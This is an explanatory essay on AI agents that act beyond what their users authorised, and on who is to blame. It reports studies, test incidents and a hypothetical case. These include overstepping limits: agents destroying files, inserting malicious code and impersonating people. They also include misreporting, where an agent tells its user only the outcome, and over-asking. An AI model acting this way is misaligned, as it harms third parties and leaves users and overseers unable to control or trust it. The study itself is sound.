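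Four recent models ran every task at two levels of reasoning effort and in three software set-ups, and they overstepped in 19.2 per cent of the 6,864 runs. More reasoning effort made practically no difference to the overall rate, and neither did success at the task, which suggests that the problem won't disappear just because models become more capable. The researchers built the test from cases where agents had already overstepped, so the figure doesn't estimate how often everyday tasks go wrong.

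The agents consulted the user before finishing in about a third of the runs. They overstepped in 14.0 per cent of those runs and in 21.6 per cent of the others. The gap remained after Zhang and colleagues adjusted for the model, the software, the reasoning effort and the subject of the task. Asking may have prevented some oversteps, but agents may also ask more often when a boundary is easy to see and they would have respected it anyway. The simulated user always refused proposals that went too far, so the formula's error rate was zero. Real users would probably prevent fewer oversteps.

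Agents can overstep even on routine chores. In *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026), three of four coding agents destroyed an old configuration file during a tidy-up task. Such files often hold passwords, and an agent that wasn't sure whether the user still needed the file could have left it alone with almost no downside.

### Noticing that there is something to ask

An agent asks only if it sees a reason to. In *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe a user who tells an agent to cancel Sophia Silva's flight reservation, but two reservations match. They varied what the agent's search returned in this task and fifteen similar ones.

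When the search listed both records, 36 older models acted on one of them in 20 per cent of runs on average. When it showed one record and a count of two, they acted in 54 per cent. Many of these models could report the count correctly but still cancelled the reservation it showed. When nothing indicated a second record, they acted in 79 per cent of runs, about as often as when only one existed.

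Three of the newest models did far better. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra never acted when the search listed or counted a second record, but they acted in at least 93 per cent of runs when it gave no sign of one. Given the information they had, a mistake looked very unlikely. Zhao and colleagues prove that if an agent's tools return the same results whether there is one matching record or two, the agent will act without asking equally often in both cases. A search tool that lists or counts every match can help with this in a way that better judgement can't.

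By their standard, an agent may act only if, for each assumption behind the act, it has seen that the assumption is true, the user has settled it by answering a question, or the agent has told her about the doubt while she can still undo the act. This adds looking to Horvitz's three options. Opening the second reservation requires nothing of the user and may show which one she means, so the agent should try that before interrupting her.

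They also tested reversible actions, telling 13 of the older models that the action could be undone and giving them a tool to undo it. Models that had held back became more willing to act. Twelve of the 13 acted despite a count of two. Eleven of those told the user about the doubt in half of these runs or fewer, and being able to undo an action does little to protect a user who doesn't know she has a reason to undo it.

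Adding one firmer line of instruction, which limited the agent to what the user's words authorised, cut the older models' rate of acting on a counted record from 54 to 9 per cent. But it made them less likely to act even when there was only one record and nothing to ask about.

### Questions nobody needed

Agents also ask too much, though this has been a smaller problem so far. Li and colleagues found that models could recognise when a request needed clarification, yet still asked when the same action would have been right whatever the user preferred. In *DelegationBench*, three computer-science students judged when an agent should act. The models held back in 19 to 29 per cent of the cases where most of the students would have gone ahead, and acted in 20 to 59 per cent of the cases where most would not have.

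When the user had not asked for the proposed action, every model became much less willing to take it, while a narrow majority of the students' votes still favoured going ahead. Three students are too few to represent users in general, but people evidently differ about how much initiative they want. A developer who sets one threshold for asking will annoy some users with questions and surprise others by acting without asking.

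### Why OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it after internal tests. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, told Live Science in *'Autonomy always begins with something a human hands it'* that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within scope and authorisation, or for how it reports its work to the user. She gave no figures for how often the model failed to ask, but it is notable that a developer withheld a model partly because it did not reliably seek permission.

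The decision came days after a report from Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. According to Live Science, agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had taken unsanctioned actions in the real world in 10 of 122 test runs. In the most serious cases, an agent tried to put malicious code into an open-source project and invented identities to persuade its maintainer. Mistakes in the set-up had made some tasks difficult or impossible to complete as intended, and some agents then looked for other ways to complete them.

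Alice's agent did the same when it found the document unavailable. An unexpected obstacle is usually a good reason to ask, because the user gave her instruction assuming the ordinary route was open. Once it is closed, the agent knows less about what she would accept, and the remaining routes tend to be riskier.

Jain's complaint about reporting matters as much as the one about permission. An agent can ask its user far fewer questions if it takes reversible steps and tells her afterwards, but only if its reports are accurate. Loris Degioanni, founder of the security company Sysdig, told Live Science that overseers should monitor an agent through records it cannot alter, rather than rely on its own account. A user can do this on a small scale by checking the agent's summary against her bank statement.

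## Responsibility for an outcome one did not choose

A user who never checks her agent's work may first learn that it harmed someone when that person contacts her. Suppose Leah, who makes ceramics, asks her AI agent to get her a pitch at her town's one-weekend Christmas market, which is already full. The agent writes to the organiser posing as Ruth, a cheesemaker, to give up Ruth's pitch, then applies for it in Leah's name. It tells Leah only that she has a pitch. Ruth loses the €400 profit she would have made, plus €150 worth of cheese that spoils. Ruth will probably ring Leah first, even though Leah did not choose any of this.

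### What Ruth might mean by "responsible"

Leah is certainly a cause of Ruth's loss, because the agent would not have written to the organiser if Leah hadn't wanted a pitch. The organiser is also a cause, because they didn't check who sent the email. In *Being Responsible and Being a Victim of Circumstance*, the legal philosopher Tony Honoré (1998) points out that after a road accident we can correctly name the driver's misjudgement as the cause, or the disrepair of the road, or the shortage of money that led to the disrepair, depending on what we want to find out. Since a loss can have so many causes, being one of them doesn't settle who owes Ruth anything.

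Ruth may mean that Leah is to blame. Philosophers usually require both control and knowledge for blame. *Legal and Moral Responsibility* (2009) illustrates these conditions with a visitor who breaks a Ming vase in someone's hall. He is not to blame if a running child knocked him into it, because he had no control over his fall. He is also not to blame if the owner had just put the vase behind the door he opened, because he had no reason to expect it there. But his ignorance does not excuse him if he should have known about the vase.

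A person who had no control over an outcome when it happened may have had control earlier. In English law, a man can be guilty of being drunk in the street even if police officers carried him there. *Legal and Moral Responsibility* calls this unjust, unless he ended up there only because he had chosen to get drunk. Porter (2021), in *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, similarly traces responsibility for such harms back to the decision to delegate. Porter thinks people who delegate are to blame if they were negligent, and also if their purpose did not justify the risk to others. Getting a pitch at a Christmas market is a respectable purpose, but it would not justify much risk to anyone. So whether Leah is to blame depends on how risky it was to give this agent this task in the words she used, and on how much of that risk she should have foreseen.

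Ruth may only want an explanation. If you find your parked car badly damaged and I tell you that I drove into it, you may not blame me straight away, since I could have swerved to avoid a small boy. But you would expect me to explain, and you could criticise me if I shrugged and walked off. This obligation to explain is called answerability. According to *Legal and Moral Responsibility*, it is typically strict in ordinary moral life, meaning that we owe an explanation even for harm we caused by blameless accident. Someone who takes your umbrella by mistake should at least tell you that he thought it was his.

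When an agent acts without explaining, its user owes other people an explanation that she can't give until she finds out what happened. If Leah says "The AI did it", that could be like "Jones was driving", which denies that the act was hers, or like "my steering failed", which admits a connection and offers an excuse. The steering comparison seems better, because the agent was running Leah's errand and she is the one who can look at its log.

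Ruth may also want her money. Liability, in the sense of owing repair or payment, does not always require blame. (*Legal and Moral Responsibility* instead uses "liability" to mean being open to blame or conviction.) Honoré's example is tripping somebody up when you couldn't have avoided it. You are not to blame, but you owe them an apology, and you should help them up and take them for treatment if they need it. He also thinks parents should pay when their children break a neighbour's window, even if the law doesn't make them. Leah could likewise owe Ruth something without being to blame, though it is harder to say why, since she chose none of it.

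### The lorry driver

The philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a lorry driver who, through no fault of his own, runs over and kills a child. *Is Agent-Regret Rational?* (Sussman, 2014) gives a version in which the driver is sober, attentive and keeping to a safe speed when the child darts out. Williams expected the driver to feel something like self-reproach, and called this feeling agent-regret. A passer-by might be just as sad about the child but would not feel agent-regret. Most of us would think badly of a driver who said it wasn't his fault and carried on with his work.

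Williams used the example to argue that luck affects how we should judge what people do. Philosophers call it moral luck when "luck makes a moral difference" (Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Moral Luck*). Another driver who was exactly as careful on the same road but met nobody would have nothing to reproach himself with.

One could object that the driver's feeling proves very little. We can admire him for it and still think he is mistaken, and his friends would probably tell him so. Adams (2014), in *No Fault Responsibility for Outcomes*, offers a way to defend him by focusing less on how others should treat a person who has caused harm than on how that person should behave, given their connection with it. The driver can then have good reason to write to the parents even though nobody has good reason to blame him. But this doesn't tell us how much he should do for them, or whether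 they can demand it. *Agent-regret, accidents, and respect* draws on tort law and restorative justice for ways to respond to such people without blaming them.

Leah is also further from Ruth's loss than the driver is from the child's death. He was driving, while she is more like a passenger whose taxi has hit someone. A passenger would be shaken, and if she had told the driver to hurry, she might well feel something close to agent-regret. *Agent-Regret and the Social Practice of Moral Luck* reports Enoch's suggestion that people often have a similar feeling when their country or their loved ones do something terrible. If so, Leah can appropriately feel it about her agent, even though the agent didn't explain first. If it had told her about the email and she had let it go ahead, she would have reason to feel guilty, which is worse.

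### Taking the losses with the gains

Honoré thinks we are responsible for what we do, including its unintended results, regardless of how anyone feels about it. We get credit when it goes well and discredit when it goes badly. He calls this outcome responsibility. A business manager gets credit for a good year even if the market simply moved in her favour, so she can't disown a bad year because it moved against her. Honoré argues that treating people as responsible encourages good behaviour, and that it gives them a sense of who they are, because a personal history consists largely of achievements and failures.

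Zellentin (2018), in *Outcome Responsibility*, finds several arguments in Honoré and the political philosopher David Miller for the view that people can be responsible for outcomes they did not choose. One is that our talents are as much a matter of luck as our failings, so if we claim the results of our talents, consistency means we also have to accept the results of our failings. Another is that holding people responsible in this way benefits everyone overall.

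The argument from consistency has some force against Leah. She sent the agent out without knowing what it would do, hoping to benefit. If it had noticed a genuine cancellation at three in the morning, she would have taken the pitch and the profits without hesitation. It therefore seems unfair for her to keep the gains from good surprises and leave Ruth to bear the bad ones.

But luck does not even out for everybody. A trader who uses an agent every day may gain enough to cover an occasional large loss, while someone who tries one once and has to pay €550 has no earlier gains to set against it. The view is harder still on people whose abilities fall short through no fault of their own. Miller says that an unusually clumsy person who breaks things in a shop full of cut glass should know to stay out of it. By the same reasoning, an elderly man who can't follow what his agent does should manage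 without one. That is a lot to ask if his bank has closed its branch and expects customers to use an assistant.

Zellentin argues that outcome responsibility can create a duty to repair only if the loss is also wrongful. Ruth's loss is wrongful because the pitch was hers. Zellentin also thinks it is unfair to apply a useful convention, such as "whoever causes the damage pays", to people who acted before it existed. Users of AI agents can fairly complain that the conventions are not yet settled. Zellentin's own argument therefore relies instead on the fact that a person brought about the harm through their own agency. Leah can accept this but still dispute that she brought about the harm in the relevant way, since she only delegated.

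On Honoré's view, the missing explanation changes little, because people are responsible for the results of their actions even though nobody can foresee them all. It matters more if someone else knew the risk. Zellentin thinks someone who carefully tends a bonfire but sets fire to a neighbour's shed should normally pay for the damage, but perhaps not if the neighbour had coated the shed in something flammable without telling them. Similarly, if a developer knows its agents sometimes impersonate people and doesn't say so, Leah has taken a risk without knowing what was at stake, and the developer has a weak case for making her cover the loss.

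### Having the chance to stay indoors

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon asks when it is fair to leave a loss with the person who suffers it. In *The Significance of Choice* (1988), he imagines officials who must dig up hazardous waste near a residential area and move it somewhere safer. Some chemicals will escape, but anyone who stays indoors and away from the site will be safe. The officials build fences, wet down the material and send out warnings by post, radio, television and loudspeaker. Two people are hurt anyway. A man who never heard about the danger goes for his usual walk. A woman who heard the warnings but didn't take them seriously sneaks past the guards and climbs the fence to watch.

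Scanlon thinks the woman who climbed the fence can't complain mainly because she had a choice under good conditions, and much less because she made one. He therefore rejects what he calls the Forfeiture View, that she gave up her right to complain by choosing to climb. His example is a man who hears the warning, forgets it, and is exercising in his yard when the trucks go by. This man never decided to take a risk, but if the officials did enough to warn him, he can't complain either. People have reason to want such warnings because they make harm easier to avoid. The walker did not get that protection. He may still have no claim against the officials, since reaching everyone would have been extremely expensive, but they left him in a worse position than the woman.

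*Responsibility and the Value of Choice* (2013) applies the idea to software, using the example of someone in a hurry who clicks "Agree" on terms he hasn't read and then wonders whether he has promised half his income to Bill Gates. Scanlon thinks that failing to read a form doesn't automatically release a person from it. But clicking "Agree" can bind him only if he should reasonably have understood what he was agreeing to, and whether it does also depends on how much he stands to lose and how much releasing him would burden others.

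The missing explanation matters most here. Suppose the organiser finds out about the false email and bans Leah from next year's market, and the developer tells her that she used the agent at her own risk. Scanlon's lecture handout *Health Care and Responsibility* (2019) separates claims that justify blame from claims that limit what others owe a person. The developer's reply is about what the developer owes Leah, so it could be wrong even if she was rather foolish. The reply assumes that she had an adequate opportunity to avoid the ban. She would have been like the woman at the fence if the agent had told her what it was about to write and she had let it, but it told her nothing, so she was more like the walker.

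A general warning that agents make mistakes did not give Leah good options, though the developer may reply that she had her opportunity when she accepted the terms containing it. It is like telling residents that there may be dangerous chemicals somewhere in town this year, which they could avoid only by staying indoors for the rest of the year. The officials could also say that warning the walker would have been a great burden, whereas the developer could easily have shown Leah an email before sending it.

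Alex Voorhoeve, in *Scanlon on Substantive Responsibility* (2007), raises a good objection about the woman at the fence, whom he calls Curious. In the version he discusses, the warning itself made her curious, so she would have been safer without it. If a choice is valuable because it helps people avoid harm, hers had no value to her, and it is hard to see why it should count against her. Scanlon answers that warnings are valuable to people in general. Voorhoeve replies that officials often know how a population will react to a warning and have no good reason to ignore that reaction.

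Voorhoeve then imagines the officials choosing between two campaigns. A standard warning would reach everyone, but one curious person would go to the site anyway. A more vivid warning would deter everyone who saw it, but it costs more, so it would miss one walker. Most people would rather protect the walker, and Voorhoeve argues that Scanlon can't explain why. Voorhoeve thinks we should ask what outcomes a person could achieve with the options they have, and how well placed they are, given their dispositions, to achieve the good ones.

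Developers can collect this sort of information about their users, and by Voorhoeve's standard, a permission request that most tired users approve without reading is poor protection. Those users could still have stopped the act by reading the request, an option Leah did not have.

None of this addresses Ruth's complaint. She had not installed an agent or accepted any terms, and may never have heard of Leah. Even a perfect explanation to Leah would only have affected how Leah and the developer should divide the cost. Ruth can ask each of them what they did to protect her, and it would be a weak answer from either to say that Leah wasn't told.

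### Responsibility that one has to take

Enoch thinks Williams was right that the lorry driver should feel agent-regret, but wrong about what this shows. In *Being Responsible, Taking Responsibility, and Penumbral Agency* (2011), he distinguishes being responsible from taking responsibility. I am already responsible for my own actions, whether I admit it or not, and I can't become responsible for Thomas Jefferson's owning slaves. The actions of my young children and my country, and the consequences of my actions that I don't control, fall between these two cases, in an area Enoch calls "penumbral agency". I am not already responsible for these things, but I can make myself responsible by taking responsibility for them, and sometimes I have a moral duty to do so.

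On this reading, a driver who shrugs off the child's death neglects a duty. He has the duty only because of bad luck, but many ordinary duties arise by chance, such as the duty to help when you are the only person near a stranger who has collapsed. Enoch can therefore accept agent-regret and still deny that luck makes anyone more or less responsible.

The account seems to fit Leah well. If she had approved the email, it would have been her own act. Because the agent never explained it, the email lies at the edge of her agency. Leah could truthfully tell Ruth, "I never told it to do that," but it would be shabby to say only that and hang up. *Moral Entanglement* distinguishes three things people mean by taking responsibility: accepting fault, assuming obligations and fulfilling them. Without accepting fault, Leah can tell Ruth that the email wasn't her idea and that she will sort it out, and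 then do so. *The Pluralist View of Taking Responsibility* (Boll, 2024) lists, among the questions in a recent debate, whether anyone can intelligibly take responsibility for the results of AI.

One difficulty is that if Leah refuses, she never becomes responsible for Ruth's loss, and Ruth seems to depend on Leah's goodwill. Enoch could say that the refusal is Leah's own act and that Ruth can blame her for it. That is true, but Ruth is €550 short, and her complaint is about the money rather than Leah's attitude.

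It is also unclear how far the duty extends. Mason (2023), in *Pitfalls of Being in the World*, calls Enoch's account "very broad" compared with those of Susan Wolf and Joseph Raz, who discuss only what people do inadvertently. Mason also mentions the familiar worry that preconceptions about gender, race and class distort people's views of what they should be like, and so affect what they are inclined to take responsibility for. A duty that people fulfil by volunteering to take responsibility may fall mostly on those who already apologise too readily. A developer could easily exploit this by letting its most conscientious users bear the losses.

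### What Leah said, and what she did next

Suppose Leah's instruction was careful and narrow: "Fill in the application form on the market's website, and don't contact anyone else." If she had no reason to expect the agent to ignore it, she is not to blame, but she still owes Ruth an explanation. If the market hasn't started, she should tell the organiser that the email was false and give up the pitch, just as you would return an umbrella you had taken by mistake.

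It is less clear whether she should also pay the €550 if it is too late for that. On Honoré's argument she has some reason to, since she hoped to profit from the agent's work. But she did about as much as a user can to prevent the loss, and if she does pay, she has a strong claim to recover the money from whoever supplied the agent. It would be fairer for her to help Ruth get the money directly from the supplier. If nobody else will pay, a decent person in her place would probably offer a share, because she sent the agent out and Ruth did nothing to cause the loss.

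Now suppose Leah wrote, "Just get me a pitch, I don't want to know how." People often say this innocently, as they might to a plumber. Whether Leah did depends on what she thought she might hear. She was saving time if she expected a dull report about forms and phone calls, but she was wilfully ignorant if she suspected that there was no honest way into a full market and did not want that confirmed.

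Her ignorance is then a poor excuse, because she could have ended it with one question. Her position is also weaker on Scanlon's account if the agent would have explained its plan and she told it not to. She is then like a resident who switches off the radio as the warning begins, and who can't complain to the developer that she had no chance to avoid trouble. Waiving an explanation that her agent owes her doesn't change what she owes Ruth.

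Leah is to blame for taking a risk with other people's interests. If the agent did the sort of thing she was trying not to hear about, she is nearly as much to blame as someone who knew. Otherwise she is less to blame. Some people would say that in both cases she is as much to blame as if she had known, since she was prepared to accept whatever the agent did and avoided the details only to have an excuse. But people who avoid finding out usually have some range of things in mind. Leah may have suspected that the agent would pester the organiser or exaggerate her sales, and the impersonation may have horrified her.

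Finally, suppose that Leah gave the careful instruction, but Ruth rings her on the Friday evening before the market and tells her what has happened. Leah is sorry, but she has already packed the van, so she keeps the pitch. She had neither control nor knowledge when the agent sent the email, but by Friday she has both. Although she is still not to blame for the impersonation, she is to blame for most of Ruth's loss because she could have prevented it with a phone call. This is true whether or not keeping the pitch counts as ratifying what the agent did.

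It is harder to say what Leah owes if Ruth rings on Sunday evening, when the market is over. Suppose Leah made a profit of €700 and would have made €200 by selling the same pots online, so the pitch was worth €500 to her. It seems reasonable to ask her for that amount even if she did nothing wrong, because paying it leaves her no worse off than if the agent had done nothing. The work of making the pots and standing in the cold for two days is a reason to let her keep some of the €500, but hardly all of it.

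The last €50 of Ruth's loss would come out of Leah's own pocket. Ruth can't ask for it on the ground that Leah is keeping a benefit, so she would need to rely on Honoré's argument or on a duty to take responsibility. If Leah had known on Friday and kept the pitch anyway, she should pay the full €550, however little she earned.

Some benefits can't be handed back. Bird could not return the place he gained in the gym queue. If a café owner saw Leah's bowls at the market and now orders from her every month, Leah can't pass that customer on to a cheesemaker. She can still tell the organiser the truth and ask that Ruth get first choice of pitch next year.

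## Whether anyone is to blame when the AI chose the means

Leah's careful instruction clears her of blame for the false email. But if she had used a human assistant and he had impersonated Ruth, he would be to blame. When the assistant is an AI agent, it is hard to say who is to blame instead. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap, a harm for which someone should be to blame but nobody meets the conditions for blame.

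### The argument for a gap

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) begins with ordinary machines. A man who burns down his house with a candle is responsible because he knew what candles do. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because nothing the man knew let him control the explosion.

Matthias thinks that machines that learn don't fit this pattern. Suppose the lifts in an office tower keep adjusting to the traffic, and one day they leave an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, so that she misses an important meeting and somebody loses a lot of money. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the system had changed its own settings since it was installed. Nor could the manufacturer have removed all the errors beforehand, since a system that learns by trial and error has to make some. The argument runs:

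1. A person is to blame for an outcome only if they had control over it and knew the relevant facts.
2. The makers and users of a learning machine can neither control nor foresee its particular acts well enough.
3. The machine cannot be to blame either.
4. So nobody is to blame for some of the harm such machines do.

Matthias argues mainly for the second premise and takes the third for granted. In 2007 the philosopher Robert Sparrow defended the third premise in a similar argument about autonomous weapons. He held that only something that can be punished can be responsible, and that only something that can suffer can be punished. Matthias thought society could not do without learning machines, but Sparrow concluded that it would be wrong to send autonomous weapons to war, because somebody must be responsible for the deaths.

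Most of today's AI agents are unpredictable mainly because they plan as they go; they do not retrain themselves as they work. That is enough to keep the second premise plausible, but Matthias also assumed that people often can't supervise a learning machine, because it knows more than they do or works too fast. Unlike a lift choosing whether to go to the 34th floor, an AI agent can often stop and ask first. If a developer or user lets it run without asking, their lack of control is partly their own doing.

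### Blame for an earlier decision

A dog owner who opens a playground gate and lets his untrained dog run loose controls that decision, even though he doesn't control whether the dog bites anyone. Porter's account similarly traces blame for an AI system's harms back to the decision to delegate. Matthias half accepts this in a footnote, where he says the lift manufacturer might be responsible for selling the lifts if the manual did not properly warn of the dangers. He calls this a different point because it concerns the sale, not the half-hour wait. But we blame the dog's owner for the bite as well as for opening the gate, and being unable to predict which child the dog would bite doesn't excuse him.

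Developers often have this general kind of knowledge. If tests show that an agent oversteps on one errand in a thousand, and users give it two million errands a month, the developer can expect about 2,000 oversteps a month without knowing which errands they will be. Matthias dismisses such statistics because they don't guarantee that a particular error won't happen, but blame doesn't usually require knowledge of the particular case. A caterer who knows that his fridge spoils one tray in fifty can't excuse himself by saying he didn't know who would eat from the spoiled tray.

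Whether someone could have foreseen a harm depends on how broadly we describe it. "Something may go wrong" is true of every tool, so foreseeing that much is hardly grounds for blame. No one could have foreseen that "it may cancel a stranger's place in Thursday's pilates class." A reasonable test is whether a careful person could have learned from the description what to guard against. "It may look for another way in when the ordinary one is closed" passes this test, because it gives a developer a reason to block certain steps and a user a reason to take care with full classes and full markets. This risk has been much easier to foresee since the incidents of 2026.

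Burgess (2026), in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, holds that whoever accepts an output and acts on it is responsible for that choice, and that an agent's owner is ultimately responsible for the agent. The first claim works well for a user who reads a draft email and sends it, but when an agent acts before it explains, the user has had nothing to accept or refuse. The second claim gives Ruth someone to contact, but it doesn't show that the owner did anything wrong.

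Tracing blame to an earlier decision works only if that decision was a bad one. An agent may still harm somebody when the developer tested it thoroughly, warned users clearly and built in sensible checks, and the user gave a narrow instruction. Both took reasonable care. If there is a responsibility gap, it covers only cases like this, so it is much smaller than the second premise suggests. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* likewise summarises Matthias's claim as a matter of degree: the less people can control a technology directly, the less we can reasonably hold them responsible for it.

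### Harm without blame

Many harms are nobody's fault, and we don't usually find this puzzling. In one of Matthias's examples, a NASA technician is steering a vehicle on Mars by remote control during a sandstorm, with a twenty-minute radio delay, and the vehicle falls into a hole. Matthias says that nobody is responsible and that society bears the loss. He then imagines a vehicle that learns to steer itself and also falls into a hole. He sees a responsibility gap in this second case, but it is not obvious why he sees one there and not in the first.

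Johannes Himmelreich, a philosopher who has written about military robots, suggests that there is a responsibility gap only if a person who had done what the machine did would have been responsible for it. By this test, the self-driving vehicle creates no gap if a careful driver could have made the same mistake. The email to the market organiser does seem to create one, because anyone who knowingly wrote it would be to blame.

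Peter Königs accepted in 2022 that there may be such gaps but doubted that anyone had shown why they are a problem. Blame is useful because it discourages carelessness and helps victims get an explanation and some money. But we can often get these things without blaming anyone. Leah can explain what happened, and a company can pay for damage that was not its fault. Ruth may still want somebody to admit having wronged her, which nobody can truthfully do if everyone took reasonable care. That is a loss for her, though a smaller one than losing €550.

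Daniel Tigard goes further and denies that technology creates a responsibility gap at all. He argues that our ways of holding others responsible are flexible enough to cope, since they include demanding answers and correcting behaviour, even a machine's. He is right that answerability can remain when no one can be blamed. But correcting an agent's settings is more like training a dog than blaming a person, so his reply changes what we mean by responsibility without closing the gap in blame.

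John Danaher argues that we should welcome some responsibility gaps when machines make tragic choices, in which every option leaves a serious moral claim unmet. A doctor with two patients and one ventilator may feel guilty for years even if she chose as well as anyone could. If a machine made the choice, nobody would have to feel that guilt, and Danaher thinks this is sometimes worth having no one responsible. His argument gives little reason to welcome a gap in the gym and market cases, because neither agent faced a tragic choice. Each could have left the stranger alone and reported that there was no place.

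### Whether the AI could be to blame

We could also reject the third premise and blame the AI. Semler (2025), in *On Artificial Moral Agency*, points out that we judge the destruction of a house differently depending on whether a gust of wind, a giraffe or a human did it, because only the human is a moral agent. Semler thinks an AI system could in principle be one too, even without being conscious, but it would have to be able to act intentionally and respond to moral reasons, and have some moral understanding.

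Semler argues that existing systems fall short on all of these. To act intentionally, a system needs mental states such as beliefs. Some philosophers think that a thing has beliefs if we can best explain its behaviour by supposing that it does, and others think that it needs inner states that represent the world. Semler concludes that today's AI has no mental states on either view. Semler also concludes that AI systems show only minimal moral competence.

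The second part of this argument is more likely to become outdated than the first. Semler finished the thesis in January 2025, and AI agents have since become far more capable. If an agent reliably noticed when a plan would wrong somebody, there would be more reason to think it responds to moral reasons. It is less clear that better performance would show that it had beliefs. A fluent apology like the one Bird received shows very little, because a language model can produce one whether or not it understands what it did.

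Semler also separates agents that can act wrongly from agents that we can hold responsible. Something could act wrongly without being an agent we can hold responsible, and its wrong acts would then be genuine responsibility gaps. Semler puts existing AI in neither group. If that is correct, the false email was a harmful event, like storm damage, and the only wrong acts were those of people who were careless about it.

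Most of us would still say that the agent sent the email. Luciano Floridi, a philosopher of information, offered a way to make sense of this in 2025 by describing AI as agency without intelligence. An AI system can interact with its surroundings, change its state without outside instruction and adapt, all without a mind or intentions. Semler would call this behaviour, not action, but neither account describes a machine that deserves blame.

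Semler and Danaher have a larger disagreement. Semler thinks it is wrong to delegate moral decisions to AI even when its answers are accurate, because this replaces a moral action with mere behaviour. The doctor with one ventilator would be rid of her guilt, but nobody would have made a decision about her patients. This objection seems serious when software chooses between two patients, but its force probably depends on the decision, and it seems weak when the choice is between two trains.

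### Whose risks the agent takes

It is often unclear whom an AI agent is making choices for. Thoma (2022), in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, calls this the moral proxy problem. The agent could stand in for its user, or for a designer or regulator who controls many such agents at once. Thoma shows that the user should sometimes want the agent to take different risks than the designer or regulator should.

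In Thoma's example, a rescue centre can send its team to only one of two accidents. The team will certainly save one person at the first, while at the second it has a 50 per cent chance of saving three people and otherwise saves nobody, an average of 1.5. Many human coordinators would choose the certain rescue, and Thoma sees nothing irrational or immoral in that. But a designer may have to settle a hundred such choices at once. Always choosing the certain rescue would save 100 people, while always choosing the gamble would save 150 on average, with less than a half per cent chance of saving fewer than 100. Insisting on the certain rescue then looks unreasonably cautious for the designer.

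Suppose an airline offers Nadia €100 for a cancelled flight, and her agent could refuse it and pursue a claim with a 50 per cent chance of winning her €300. A developer with thousands of users will notice that pressing every such claim brings in €150 on average. Nadia may have only one such claim in her life and prefer the certain €100. If the agent presses the claim without telling her and loses, it has taken a risk she would have declined, even though the risk made sense for the developer's users as a group. The formulas for when an agent should ask also tend to favour such risks, because they compare averages.

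Thoma suggests that an agent that stands in for its user should let her set how much risk it takes. If the designer can't find out what she wants, one attractive rule is to adopt the most cautious attitude to risk that is still reasonable. Explaining first is simpler when there is time, since Nadia can answer a question about €100 in a few seconds. But following users' caution almost certainly makes the total result worse, as with Thoma's cautious self-driving cars, which would kill more people overall.

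The designer's case for gambling depends on the outcomes being independent, as Thoma assumes. If all hundred rescues depended on the same weather forecast, they would save either 300 people or nobody, and the designer would face the coordinator's gamble on a larger scale. Agents that run on the same language model may well make the same mistake at the same time, so their developers have less reason to ignore risk than the example suggests.

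Thoma thinks this makes it harder to say that users and designers share responsibility. It seems unfair to hold Nadia responsible for a gamble that makes sense only when repeated across thousands of people, and equally unfair to hold a designer responsible for the total losses from caution that users wanted. Users and designers can still share blame when both were careless. But if an agent took a risk its user would have declined, and the developer had set the level of risk without telling her, the developer should be held responsible.

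### What people ask for when they can leave the means open

Someone who gives an agent a goal and lets it choose how to reach it may be more to blame than she seems. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025), participants saw ten die rolls and were paid, in cents, the number they reported for each, so they could earn more by lying. The first study randomly assigned 597 people either to report the rolls themselves or to instruct a simple program to do it.

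About 95 per cent of those who reported for themselves were honest. Others had to write a rule telling the program what to report for each number, and about 75 per cent of them asked for honest reports. Among people who chose example data to train the program, about 50 per cent did. The last group turned a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit", and about 15 per cent chose full accuracy. A second study of 801 people let participants decide whether to delegate, and those who did behaved in nearly the same way as those who had to.

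The figure for the dial needs care because only one of the seven settings counted as honest, so someone who turned it at random would have been counted as honest 14 per cent of the time. Köbis and colleagues' main findings held when they also analysed the numbers that were reported, so the direction of the effect is more trustworthy than its size.

People who turned the dial towards profit did not decide which rolls to misreport, but they knew from the dial that they were giving up accuracy for money. Because they foresaw this kind of act, not knowing the details is a poor excuse.

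The results were less dramatic when people gave instructions in ordinary language, as most users of AI agents do. In a later study, 390 people wrote instructions for human and machine assistants, and by their own classification about a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating. They did not ask machines to cheat significantly more often than they asked humans. But across the die game and a similar game about declaring income for tax, human assistants carried out only about 25 to 40 per cent of the instructions to cheat fully, although they were paid to comply, while the language models carried out about 60 to 95 per cent. These models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may refuse more often. Still, a human assistant's conscience protects third parties from dishonest instructions, and switching to software may remove that protection.

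*Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports that delegation made people behave better, not worse, in a game where a group must contribute enough to avoid a shared loss.

### Whom people blame

Studies of how people assign blame can suggest who is likely to be blamed, but not who deserves it. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) gave people in Britain and the United States stories in which someone hacks bank accounts to make money. Participants rated how much the human and the AI were to blame on separate scales from 0 to 100.

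| Who did what in the story | Blame for the human | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| The human told the AI to hack, and it did | 87 | 47 |
| The human asked for money, and the AI chose to hack | 50 | 74 |
| The AI chose both the goal and the hacking | 49 | 73 |
| The AI asked for money, and the human chose to hack | 94 | 26 |

People blamed whoever chose the illegal means more, which seems reasonable. But they blamed the user in the third story, who had not even asked for money, as much as the user in the second. They also blamed a human who chose to hack more than an AI that made the same choice.

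Other results are harder to justify. When Carro and Lagnado described the AI in the second story as two parts, a language model and a tool that carries out its plans, the user's average blame fell from 50 to 28, although he had done the same thing. In another version they added a developer who had skipped security tests, and people judged the user less harshly while their view of the AI hardly changed. People reading that version were also told that the user had gone shopping and left the AI unsupervised, which should if anything have increased his blame.

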